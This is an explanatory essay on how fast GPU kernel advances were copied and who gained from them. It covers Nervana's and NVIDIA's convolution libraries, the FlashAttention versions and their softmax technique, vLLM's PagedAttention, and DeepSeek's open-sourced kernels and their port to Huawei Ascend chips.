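Nervana had about a twofold advantage over NVIDIA in mid-2015, but its lead over the best rival was smaller. On AlexNet, Nervana took 109 ms and fbfft took 136 ms, which made Nervana 1.25× as fast. On Overfeat the two were level. Nervana was well ahead of everyone only on VGG, which has small filters.

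NVIDIA closed most of the gap with a single release. On 7 July 2015, it announced cuDNN 3 and said it would train AlexNet twice as fast as version 2. In Chintala's figures, AlexNet's time fell by more than half, from 231 ms to 96 ms. Nervana's best time was 92 ms with 16-bit storage and 101 ms with 32-bit, so which library was faster depended on the precision. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA @ ICML 2015* (2015), the new version had FFT convolutions and, like Nervana's library, routines tuned for Maxwell. NVIDIA had rejected FFT convolutions in 2014, but added them about seven months after Facebook's paper.

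Nervana then went ahead again. Perkins lists its entry in the last table as a Winograd kernel, and the results fit that. On AlexNet, where two of the five convolution layers use larger filters, cuDNN 4 was still faster, at 71 ms against Nervana's 78 ms with 16-bit numbers and 81 ms against 87 ms with 32-bit. Nervana was much faster on VGG and GoogLeNet. MaryT_Intel's *Not so fast, FFT*, a Nervana post now on Intel's website, puts the gain over cuDNN 4 at two to three times. Chintala's figures are at or below the bottom of that range, at 1.7× for both networks with 32-bit numbers and 1.9× and 2.0× with 16-bit.

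NVIDIA announced its own Winograd kernels in *Optimizing Recurrent Neural Networks in cuDNN 5* in the first week of April 2016, a little over six months after Lavin and Gray's paper. *Deep Tensor Convolution on Multicores* (2016) describes the cuDNN kernels as derivatives of Lavin and Gray's. A later update made training networks with 3x3 convolutions 2.7 times faster, according to NVIDIA's *cuDNN 5.1 delivers 2.7x Faster Training of Networks with 3x3 Convolutions*.

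Chintala never added cuDNN 5 to his table, so there is no independent measurement of whether NVIDIA had caught up with Nervana. Nervana may have kept a smaller lead for a while through better engineering, but it no longer had an algorithm that NVIDIA lacked.

The lag was therefore six to seven months for both the FFT and Winograd's method, and about five months from Nervana's first kernels to the announcement of cuDNN 3. Nervana's two leads were about as large as expected from a lag of that length. In *DeepMark* (2016), a proposal for a broader benchmark, Chintala estimated that convolution had become 4 to 10 times faster in two years, or 2 to 3.2 times faster each year. At that pace, the formula lead = g^L gives a lead of 1.4× to 1.8× for a six-month lag. This is only a rough check, because part of the improvement came from faster chips, which gave no software maker a lead.

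### Why copying was so fast

Nearly all the competitors worked openly. Lavin built maxDNN from Gray's published code and Krizhevsky's design. Nervana gave its kernels the same functions and arguments as cuDNN's, so programmers could easily switch between them. Lavin and Gray published the full algorithm, including the numbers needed to implement it, and Nervana included its Winograd kernels in neon, its open-source framework. The method was also available for other makers' chips by November 2016, when Ragate, Vladimirov and Zhang (2016) published an open-source version for Intel processors in *FALCON Library*.

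Nervana's licence had been stricter at first. For the early 2015 preview, it allowed only non-commercial use and had a clause on reverse engineering. NVIDIA still matched the kernels within months, perhaps because its engineers already knew how to write assembly for their own chips and needed only a reason to do it for convolution.

Chintala's page supplied one by showing every developer and customer which library was slowest, and by how much. He wrote in April 2016 that he had started it to increase competition, and that developers had responded "with a deep sense of prestige for being on top". He was not a neutral judge of his own project's influence, but the timing supports his account. NVIDIA's library took more than twice as long as Nervana's on AlexNet in one version of the table and about the same time in the next.

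### What the lead was worth

Users gained the most directly, and they paid nothing for the software. A Flickr researcher told NVIDIA in 2015 that training one of Flickr's networks took about sixteen days on a single Titan X. A twofold speed-up would have cut this to about eight.

NVIDIA let anyone use cuDNN for free, even commercially, because it made its money from chips. Framework developers found the library easy to adopt, and Caffe users could turn it on with one setting during installation. By 2016, Caffe, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch all relied on cuDNN. In Chintala's last table, TensorFlow's times were within about 6% of those for cuDNN 4 called from Torch. Yangqing Jia, who created Caffe, remarked in the discussion of *DeepMark* that almost everyone was using the same library, so the benchmark was really measuring each framework's overhead.

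This helped NVIDIA against other chip makers much more than against Nervana, whose kernels also ran on NVIDIA's chips. Perkins had written a version of Torch in OpenCL, a language that works on GPUs from several manufacturers, and noted that OpenCL had nothing equivalent to cuDNN. In Chintala's last table, Perkins's code took 3,437 ms on VGG, compared with 529 ms for cuDNN 4 on the same NVIDIA GPU. A buyer of another company's chip would have needed either much faster hardware or someone to write the missing kernels. NVIDIA had copied Facebook's and Nervana's best ideas into a library that ran only on its own products. It owned what Teece calls the complementary assets, and it kept this advantage long after any single kernel had stopped being special.

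Facebook's own researchers could train networks faster, and publishing fbfft let NVIDIA take over maintaining FFT convolutions. Facebook gave up an advantage that was already small on the networks people used in practice.

Nervana's kernels gave a small company a reputation for beating NVIDIA on NVIDIA's own hardware. They were probably worth more as a demonstration of skill than as a product, since Nervana was also designing a chip. Intel bought the company in August 2016, but it could not use kernels written in assembly for NVIDIA's Maxwell GPUs to speed up its own processors. Intel stopped developing neon, Nervana's deep learning framework, within a few years and dropped Nervana's chips in 2020.

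## FlashAttention and its four versions, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, transformers had become the most widely used type of network in AI, and kernel specialists were competing to speed up attention instead of convolution.

Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. For every token, the model computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the other tokens' keys to get a score for each pair, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The result for that token is the weighted average of the values. A text of N tokens has N × N scores, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

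FlashAttention is a family of free, open-source kernels for this operation. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, released the first version with four colleagues in May 2022, and he has co-written every version since.

### How the algorithm works

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes ordinary attention as three steps. The GPU first multiplies the queries by the keys and writes an N × N table of scores to main memory. It then reads the table, converts the scores to weights and writes a second table of the same size. Finally, it reads the weights, multiplies them by the values and writes the output. In one test, a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each produced about 1.1 billion scores per layer. At 16 bits each, these scores take up 2.1 GB, while the output takes up only 0.13 GB.

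Fusing the three steps into one kernel would avoid writing the tables, but the conversion from scores to weights makes this difficult. The conversion is called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ − m) / ℓ

Here sᵢ is the token's score, m is the largest score in the row, and ℓ is the sum of e^(s − m) over the whole row. Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to store, and doesn't change the weights. Both m and ℓ depend on every score in the row, so a kernel would seem to need to compute and keep the whole row before it can work out any weight.

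A method called online softmax gets around this. The kernel goes through the keys and values one tile at a time and keeps three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum so far (ℓ) and the weighted total of the values so far (O). For each new tile, it makes these updates:

m_new = the larger of m and the tile's largest score

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + the tile's sum of e^(s − m_new)

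O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + the tile's sum of e^(s − m_new) × value

The factor e^(m − m_new) corrects the earlier totals, which the kernel computed with a smaller maximum. After the last tile, the kernel divides O by ℓ to get the output.

Suppose a row has the scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile holds two of them. After the first tile, m = 2, ℓ = e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368, and O = 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.679. The second tile raises the maximum to 3, so the kernel multiplies both earlier totals by e⁻¹, or 0.368:

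ℓ = 0.368 × 1.368 + 1 + e⁻² = 1.639

O = 0.368 × 23.679 + 30 + 40e⁻² = 44.124

The output is 44.124 / 1.639 = 26.9, the same as ordinary softmax gives with all four scores at once.

The kernel discards each tile of scores as soon as it has updated the totals, so it never stores the full table. The backward pass in training uses the attention weights again. FlashAttention recomputes them from the queries, the keys and a few saved totals, which is faster than reading them from main memory.

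In the test with 1,024-token texts on an A100, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than ordinary attention but moved only 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB. The total time for the forward and backward passes fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At the A100's bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 TB per second, moving 40.3 GB takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, about half to two-thirds of the original time. Moving 4.4 GB takes 2 to 3 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth was no longer the main limit, and later versions had to gain speed in other ways.

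Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can have fundamentally less memory traffic than FlashAttention for every size of on-chip memory. A rival could still write a better kernel for a particular chip, or approximate attention. Many researchers had already tried approximation, but most of their methods saved arithmetic without saving much time.

The main ingredients of FlashAttention were public before its release in 2022. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) credits online softmax to a 2018 paper by Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein, and its use in attention to a 2021 paper by Markus Rabe and Charles Staats. Any large AI company could have combined them into a fast kernel before Dao's team did.

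### From version 1 to version 4

The speeds in this table are the highest that the developers measured with 16-bit numbers. The last column gives the lead over the fastest alternative they tested for the first three versions, and over cuDNN 9.13 in the forward pass for version 4. A later cuDNN release, which had adopted many of version 4's techniques, was about as fast.

| Version | Released | Chip | Top speed (TFLOPS) | Utilisation | Lead |
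|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2022 | A100 | 124 | 25–40% | 2–4× |
| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | 230 | 50–73% | 1.3–2.5× |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | 740, later 840 | 75%, later 85% | up to 1.18× |
| 4 | Code about July 2025, paper March 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% | 1.1–1.3× over cuDNN 9.13 |

The first version had the largest lead, but whole models sped up less than the kernel did. BERT-large, a language model, trained 15% faster with 512-token inputs than the record in MLPerf, an industry speed contest. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast with 1,024-token inputs, but the baseline was widely used public code that nobody had tuned for a record.

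For the second version, Dao reduced the arithmetic outside matrix multiplication. An A100's tensor cores can do 312 trillion operations per second, but its ordinary circuits can do only 19.5 trillion, so each ordinary operation takes 16 times as long. He also changed how the kernel divides its work. Version 1 assigned each SM a whole attention head, one of the parallel copies of attention in a layer, so a small batch of long texts might not have enough heads to occupy all 108 SMs. Version 2 could split one long text among many SMs.

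Dao credits that idea to Phil Tillet, who was outside the team and had written his own version of FlashAttention in Triton and put it in OpenAI's public code repository. Tillet's kernel was also the closest rival to version 2, which was 1.3 to 1.5 times faster in the forward pass and about two times faster in the backward pass.

By the time version 3 came out, NVIDIA was a much stronger competitor. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) report that version 3 ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 on the H100. The comparison with NVIDIA's cuDNN matters more for competition. In the forward pass on texts of 16,000 tokens, version 3 was between 1% and 12% faster than cuDNN, depending on the settings. On texts of 512 tokens, cuDNN was faster in five of the six settings. In the backward pass, version 3 was faster at every length tested, by up to 18%. A blog post about the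 release, also titled *FlashAttention-3*, acknowledges that cuDNN 9 had already used the H100's new features to speed up attention.

In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) report a somewhat larger lead for the fourth version, which ran at up to 1.3 times the speed of cuDNN 9.13 on a B200. This may understate how much their ideas added, because cuDNN 9.13 may already have contained some of them. According to the team's blog post, *FlashAttention-4*, they had been helping NVIDIA put some of version 4's techniques into cuDNN since versions 9.13 and 9.14.

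*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that was 7.3% faster than version 4 on average across 24 cases, although it was 1.5% slower in the forward pass when each token could use only the tokens before it. Stashuk and Yu work at Meta, and Shah is a co-author of versions 3 and 4. Their draft is from September 2026, six months after the paper on version 4. *AVO* (2026) used version 4 as the standard for its work on AI-written kernels.

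Lower precision can also make attention faster. In *MpFA*, Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) used 4-bit numbers for the scores and 8-bit numbers for the weighted average. Their kernel ran 1.31 to 1.33 times as fast as the 16-bit version 4 in prefill, with some loss of accuracy. When they used 4-bit numbers for both steps, the kernel was slower than version 4, because converting the weights to 4 bits took more time than the faster arithmetic saved.

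### How new chips reset the contest

Version 2 reached 73% of the A100's peak speed. On the H100, the same code reached 335 TFLOPS, about a third of that chip's peak. The H100's peak speed was 3.2 times the A100's, but version 2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on it. A company that upgraded its chips but kept its old attention kernel would have missed much of the speedup it had paid for.

Version 2 fell short of the H100's peak speed partly because it used the A100's instructions for matrix multiplication, which can reach only about two thirds of that peak. It also didn't use the H100's separate circuit for copying data, or the ability of its tensor cores to work in the background while other circuits do something else.

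The balance between different kinds of arithmetic had changed too. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with 128 numbers in each, attention takes 4 × 128³ operations of matrix arithmetic and 128² exponentials. Each SM on an H100 can do 4,096 of the matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials:

matrix arithmetic: 4 × 128³ / 4,096 = 2,048 cycles

exponentials: 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles

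If the kernel multiplies matrices and computes exponentials one after the other, the tensor cores sit idle for a third of the time. FlashAttention-3 therefore has two groups of threads take turns, so that one computes exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOPS. Overlapping the two operations within each group as well raised it to about 660.

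NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, changed this balance. A B200's tensor cores do twice as many operations per cycle, but its exponential circuits are no faster. The matrix multiplications and the exponentials now each take 1,024 cycles per tile, so even with perfect overlap the exponential circuits have no idle time.

Zadouri and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. Version 4 calculates 10% to 25% of the exponentials on the chip's general arithmetic circuits, using a polynomial that gives nearly the same results after rounding to 16 bits. It also skips the correction in online softmax unless the new maximum would change the earlier totals by a factor of more than 256. In the example with four scores, the factor is e, or about 2.7, so version 4 would keep m = 2 for the second tile. The totals would then be ℓ = 4.454 and O = 119.94, and dividing O by ℓ still gives 26.9.

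Version 3 cannot run on the new Blackwell chips, even at a lower speed, because they do not support the H100's matrix instructions. Ding and colleagues describe a series of such changes. Tensor cores took their inputs from registers on the A100, could take them from shared memory on the H100, and use a new tensor memory on Blackwell.

Even a smaller hardware update can make earlier optimisations less valuable. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, cutting the time they take per tile to 512 cycles. Version 4's polynomial is probably much less useful on the B300.

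The A100 dates from 2020, and versions 1 and 2 of FlashAttention followed about two and three years later. NVIDIA published the H100's specifications in 2022, about two years before version 3, and Blackwell's in 2024, roughly a year before the first code for version 4. Customers received the chips some time after the specifications came out, so their wait for a kernel tuned to their hardware was shorter than these gaps. Version 3 came out in the same year that NVIDIA presented Blackwell, the H100's successor, so it was only briefly the best kernel for NVIDIA's newest design, though it remained useful to companies with H100s.

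*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that version 3's 8-bit mode also does not work on the A100 or earlier chips.

### How quickly each version spread

Publishing the code made each new version available to everyone immediately, but many companies get their kernels through larger packages such as PyTorch, cuDNN and serving engines, the programs that run a trained model for many users at once. The delays below run from the release of the code to its adoption by a package. Most are upper limits, because the sources show only that a package had adopted FlashAttention by a certain date.

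| Version | Adopter | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PyTorch, Triton and Meta's xformers library | at most 14 months |
| 2 | Together AI's cloud service | none |
| 2 | PyTorch, Hugging Face and the serving engine vLLM | probably at most 17 months |
| 3 | cuDNN | none, since it already had a similar kernel |
| 4 | cuDNN | at most 8 months |
| 4 | the serving engine SGLang | at most 14 months |

The 17-month figure has the weakest support because it relies on an undated summary of *FlashAttention-2* from DAIR.AI's teaching site. The summary describes version 2 as the default in these packages and in nearly every training system of 2024.

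PyTorch took longer to adopt version 3, whose developers were still planning the integration when they published their conference paper in late 2024. In March 2026, Zadouri and colleagues were still working to get version 4 into PyTorch and Megatron. A company that relied on PyTorch alone could therefore be well behind one whose engineers installed the kernel themselves, although installing it required far less skill than writing it.

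NVIDIA caught up with version 4 about as quickly as it had caught up with Facebook and Nervana a decade earlier. By the March 2026 blog post, eight months after version 4's code became public, the latest cuDNN was about as fast. The lags for the FFT and Winograd's method had been six to seven months. This time Dao's team helped NVIDIA by working directly with its engineers.

The algorithm has been slower to benefit chip makers other than NVIDIA. In July 2023, Dao still hoped to make FlashAttention widely usable on AMD's GPUs, among other devices. The update formulas work on any chip, but most of the tuning in versions 3 and 4 depends on NVIDIA's circuits, so engineers have to redo it for other hardware. Some have done so, and Deng and colleagues mention one example, HiFA4, a 4-bit attention kernel for Huawei's Ascend chips.

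### Who gained

The companies and researchers who used FlashAttention got faster training and longer contexts for free. Dao measured the effect on two small language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Compared with training without FlashAttention, version 1 was about 1.3 times as fast at a context of 2,000 tokens and 2.2 to 2.4 times as fast at 8,000. Since everyone could use the kernel, these gains gave no company a lasting lead.

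NVIDIA gained more than most from FlashAttention, because each version made its newest chips more useful and outsiders did much of the work. NVIDIA's engineers contributed too. Dao built version 2 on the company's CUTLASS library, and Pradeep Ramani, who worked at NVIDIA, co-wrote the version 3 paper. In Teece's terms, NVIDIA again owned the complementary asset, because a kernel tuned for the H100 is worth little without an H100.

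The kernels gave Dao a strong reputation and probably helped his career. Together AI (2023), a company that rents out computing for AI models, announced him as its chief scientist on the day he released version 2. He was also about to become an assistant professor at Princeton. The NeurIPS conference later chose version 3 for a spotlight presentation.

Together AI used the release of FlashAttention-2 to attract customers and staff. It offered the new version on its own service the same day, and Dao's post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs there. Competing cloud providers could download the same code that day, so it is hard to tell how many customers came because of FlashAttention. The lasting benefit to Together AI was more likely Dao's expertise and reputation than the kernel.

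Insiders may still have had a head start. Dao wrote in July 2023 that he had been working on version 2 for a few months, so people close to him could have used it before the public did. In his tests, version 2 made training 4% to 8% faster than version 1 at a context length of 2,000 tokens, then the standard limit, and 29% faster at 8,000. On a training run that cost $20 million with version 1, this would save roughly $0.7 million to $1.6 million at the shorter length and $4.5 million at the longer one. The savings would be smaller for larger models, because attention makes up a smaller share of their computation at the same context length.

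A head start in attention kernels is worth more now that models process much longer texts. Deng and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model with FlashAttention-4 and found that attention took 72.5% of the GPU's time in prefill at 128,000 tokens. A rival whose attention kernel took 1.3 times as long would need about 22% more time for the whole prefill. With short texts, the same difference might hardly matter.

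Several companies could have had such a head start with version 4. Meta and Together AI employed some of its authors, and both provided computing power for the project, as did xAI. But the code was public for eight months before the paper came out, so any company that followed the project could use it before then. Microsoft AI used its own kernel until version 4 was available, and version 4 was 1.14 times as fast at attention.

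Insiders also change employers. Vijay Thakkar was a senior architect at NVIDIA when version 2 came out, and he co-authored version 3 while there. The conference paper on version 4 (Zadouri et al.) lists him at Meta.

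## DeepSeek's published kernels and the open serving engines

FlashAttention speeds up one operation, but a company that sells access to a model also needs a serving engine, the software that controls which requests the GPU runs together and where it stores their data. Two of the most popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, are free. vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, and SGLang appeared about half a year later. In 2025 both adopted kernels that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had written for its own models and then released for free.

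### PagedAttention and vLLM

During decode, an engine keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Kwon, Li and colleagues calculated in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) that a model with 13 billion parameters needs 800 KB of cache per token, or 1.6 GB for a conversation of 2,048 tokens. On an A100 with 40 GB of memory, the model's weights take up about 65% and leave roughly 12 GB for the caches.

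Earlier engines stored each request's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, they reserved enough space for the longest one allowed. In this example, 12 GB has room for only seven requests, even if most of them stop after a few hundred tokens. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in such engines held data.

PagedAttention manages the cache the way operating systems have long managed ordinary computer memory. The engine divides the cache into small blocks, or pages, of 16 tokens each, and gives a request a new block only when its last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, because the attention kernel looks up their locations in a table that the engine keeps. A 500-token request takes up 32 blocks, enough for 512 tokens, so 12 GB can hold 29 such requests instead of seven. The larger batches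 raise throughput. Requests can also share blocks, for example when a user asks for several answers to the same prompt.

In tests on A100s, vLLM had two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems at the same latency. The whole gain came from better use of memory. vLLM's attention kernel was 20% to 26% slower than the one in NVIDIA's FasterTransformer because it had to look up each block.

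vLLM's lead depends on what it is compared with. Orca, the strongest rival, was not public, so Kwon and colleagues wrote their own versions of it. On long chat conversations, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests as a version that always reserved the maximum memory, but only 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as an idealised version that knew the length of every answer in advance. The gain was smaller still for short requests on machines with plenty of memory.

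The Berkeley team's lead did not last long. The team released vLLM in June 2023, and Hugging Face added PagedAttention to its own serving engine within about two weeks. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM had paging when it became public in October. Rivals later wrote faster paged kernels too. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found in *vAttention* that vLLM's original paged kernel was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, which by then also supported paging.

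Paging also made new kernels harder to adopt, because someone has to rewrite each one to read scattered blocks of memory. FlashAttention-3 and the attention kernel in cuDNN 9 were both released without support for paging. A rewritten kernel can also be slower. According to Prabhu and colleagues, the paged version of FlashAttention-2 took up to 37% longer in prefill than the ordinary version.

### What DeepSeek built for the H800

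DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the main difference is that NVLink, which connects GPUs in the same machine, runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s.

Slow connections were a serious problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and each token goes through only eight of them, plus one that every token uses. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. But the experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel between them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication would have taken about as long as computation.

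DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in two ways. First, they reduced traffic on InfiniBand, the network between machines. It was the slowest connection, at 50 GB/s, while NVLink, which connects the GPUs within a machine, carried about 160 GB/s in practice. The model sends each token to at most four machines, and the token crosses InfiniBand only once for each machine. NVLink then carries it to the right experts within that machine.

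Second, they overlapped communication with computation. Their DualPipe schedule runs two batches through the model in opposite directions, so the GPU can compute on one while it sends data for the other. The communication kernels occupy 20 of the H800's 132 SMs, which leaves 112 for the model. If communication and computation each take one unit of time, doing them in turn takes two units. With perfect overlap, both finish in about 1.18 units, the time the computation takes on 112 SMs, so the speedup is at most 1.7×.

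The H800's tensor cores can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but they keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up the products. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's 8-bit matrix kernels therefore move the subtotal to the chip's ordinary circuits after every 128 products and add it to the total there with 32-bit precision. While one group of threads does this, another keeps the tensor cores busy. The kernels also give each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large number doesn't reduce the precision of all the others. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

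Memory was the third limit. With ordinary attention, V3's 128 attention heads would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer's KV cache. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses these to 512, plus a few dozen for the token's position. This cuts the cache by more than 98%, but existing attention kernels were not written for a cache of that shape, so DeepSeek needed its own.

| Limit | Was it worse on the H800 than the H100? | DeepSeek's solution | Published as |
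|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between GPUs | Yes, NVLink had less than half the speed | Fewer transfers, overlapped with computation | DeepEP and DualPipe |
| Imprecise totals in 8-bit arithmetic | No | 32-bit addition after every 128 products | DeepGEMM |
| Memory size and bandwidth | No | A compressed KV cache | FlashMLA |

Only the first problem came from the export rules. Companies with H100s also faced the other two, so DeepSeek's solutions were useful to its American competitors. Newer chips would also make some of the work unnecessary. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* recommends that chip makers support separate scales for small blocks of numbers, and notes that NVIDIA had already announced this for Blackwell.

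### The releases of February 2025

DeepSeek published FlashMLA on 24 February 2025, DeepEP on the 25th and DeepGEMM on the 26th. It reported these speeds:

- FlashMLA read up to 3,000 GB per second from the H800's memory, about 90% of the maximum. When arithmetic was the limit, it reached 580 TFLOPS, or 59% of peak.
- DeepEP moved 43 to 47 GB per second between machines, close to InfiniBand's 50.
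- DeepGEMM reached 1,350 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, or 68% of peak. It was up to 2.7 times as fast as DeepSeek's earlier tuned kernels on small matrices, but only about 1.2 times as fast on large ones.

vLLM's developers added FlashMLA within a week. SGLang's had DeepEP and DeepGEMM working together in a large system by early May, at most ten weeks after their release. NVIDIA announced Dynamo, its own software for serving models across many GPUs, on 18 March. Like DeepSeek's system, Dynamo can run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. Its engineers must have started well before February, so the three weeks do not measure how long NVIDIA took to copy anything.

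On 1 March, DeepSeek also published figures from its live service, which gave outsiders a target. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) converts the prefill figure to 9,213 tokens per second for each GPU. But 56.3% of those tokens were already cached from earlier requests, so each GPU processed 4,026 tokens per second. SGLang's team published its own results, measured on 96 H100s, about nine weeks later, on 5 May.

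| Tokens per second per GPU | DeepSeek's service (H800) | SGLang's test (H100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, without cached tokens | 4,026 | about 6,540 |
| Decode | about 1,850 | about 2,790 |

The results show that an outside team with DeepSeek's kernels could reach the same range in about two months. SGLang's figures are higher, but they don't show that its software was better, because its H100s had faster NVLink and its test used uniform prompts of 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek averaged over a full day of real traffic with longer conversations.

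SGLang's team put its cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. DeepSeek's margin looked just as wide. The company estimated that renting its GPUs would cost $87,072 a day, and that its tokens would bring in $562,027 a day if every user paid the full R1 price. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek gave discounts at night and let people use its app for free.

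Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, thinks most rivals are still far behind, according to a leaked transcript of a nearly four-hour talk he gave to potential investors in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript, which leaked in July, is genuine (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). 虎嗅网, the Chinese business site that published a long version, warns that speech-recognition software produced the text and that some numbers may be wrong (*梁文锋投资者交流会*, 2026).

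According to this transcript, DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. Liang said that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent could not do this, because without DeepSeek's optimisations their costs were probably several times higher. He gave no measurements, and he was raising money at the time. Given SGLang's results, the published kernels alone can't easily explain a gap that large. The difference could come from the rest of DeepSeek's system, such as how it spreads requests over its GPUs, or from other companies not having installed the free software properly. Liang said that DeepSeek's models remain difficult to use well even with all the information.

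### Moving to Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released the first V4 models on 24 April 2026. V4's attention differs so much from V3's that kernels written for V3 are no longer enough. According to AMD, the smaller V4-Flash model has three types of attention layer. With a context of a million tokens, one type reads about 7,900 cache entries for each new token and another reads 640, while ordinary attention would read all million. AMD's engineers had to write new kernels for each type before they could train the model at a good speed on AMD chips.

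DeepSeek now writes most of its training kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that began at Peking University. Like Triton, it leaves the low-level details to the compiler. According to *老黄最担心的事还是发生了* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), TileLang can produce code for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple GPUs, and there is a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Programmers may still have to restructure a kernel to make it fast on a new chip.

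On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released TileLang for Ascend together with Ascend versions of FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM and two other libraries. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement, in which DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel used in its training now has a fast Ascend version. DeepSeek also says that performance is close to the hardware's limit in several important tests, but gives no figures.

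These versions came 19 months after the NVIDIA originals, whereas vLLM added FlashMLA for NVIDIA chips in less than a week. DeepSeek's ideas reached Huawei's hardware much sooner than its code did. By June 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* had described a system, guided by the design of DeepSeek's service, for running the same models on 384 Ascend chips.

Ascend programs run on CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes how Huawei has tried to make CANN easier to use. In August 2025 the company announced that it would make CANN open source. It also offers a plug-in, torch_npu, that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on Ascend chips, so most developers never have to write for CANN directly. But Bruegel says that developers still find CANN harder to use than CUDA and report serious problems with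 it. It also says that CUDA has far more tuned libraries.

Bruegel's evidence for the serious problems is a *Financial Times* article from September 2024, almost a year before Huawei announced the change. Shan and Patel (2026) ran their own tests on an Ascend 950PR and, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". Both views could be right for different users. DeepSeek has expert kernel programmers and, by its own account, Huawei's full support. A smaller company that runs into a bug in CANN may have to wait for someone else to fix it.

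Liang goes further than Shan and Patel. In the extracts published in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says that CUDA's moat is quickly falling apart, for three reasons. AI can now write much of the code a rival platform needs. TileLang makes it much faster to rewrite NVIDIA's kernels. And the market for AI chips has outgrown the one for gaming chips, so there is no longer a reason for the two kinds of chip to share a design. He expected that within a year nobody would doubt that Chinese chips had usable software.

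Chris Lattner, who runs Modular, thinks the effect of AI is greatly exaggerated, because writing code is only a small part of the work and optimising it is harder. He made this argument in a *Business Insider* story that 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026) summarises. In the same story, the former NVIDIA engineer Xu Bing says that testing AI-written code is now the bottleneck, and that CUDA has the best tools for testing. None of the three men is neutral, because Lattner and Xu run companies that sell AI software and Liang needs chips he can buy.

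Even by Liang's account, good software would not make Huawei's chips equal to NVIDIA's. He says it takes four Huawei chips to replace one from NVIDIA, and that they arrive two years later than NVIDIA's. He would write off an NVIDIA chip over five years but a Huawei chip over three at most, because after that it would use too much electricity to be worth running. If two systems did the same work and cost the same to buy, the Huawei one would therefore cost at least two-thirds more per year. Liang sees Huawei's limited production as the main bottleneck.

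### Why DeepSeek gives its kernels away

DeepSeek has had free help from outsiders. DeepSeek's DualPipe method originally kept two copies of the model's parameters on the GPUs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how, by March 2025, other researchers had found that running batches in both directions was unnecessary and had removed the second copy. The developers of vLLM and SGLang also maintain the code that runs DeepSeek's models, and AMD has paid its own engineers to make V4 run well on AMD chips.

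Publishing can also turn a company's design into a standard. Once the popular engines had fast kernels for MLA, other labs could use the design without writing their own. Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, built its Kimi K2 model on nearly the same architecture in 2025. Each lab that adopts the design gives engine developers and chip makers another reason to optimise for the tensor shapes DeepSeek uses.

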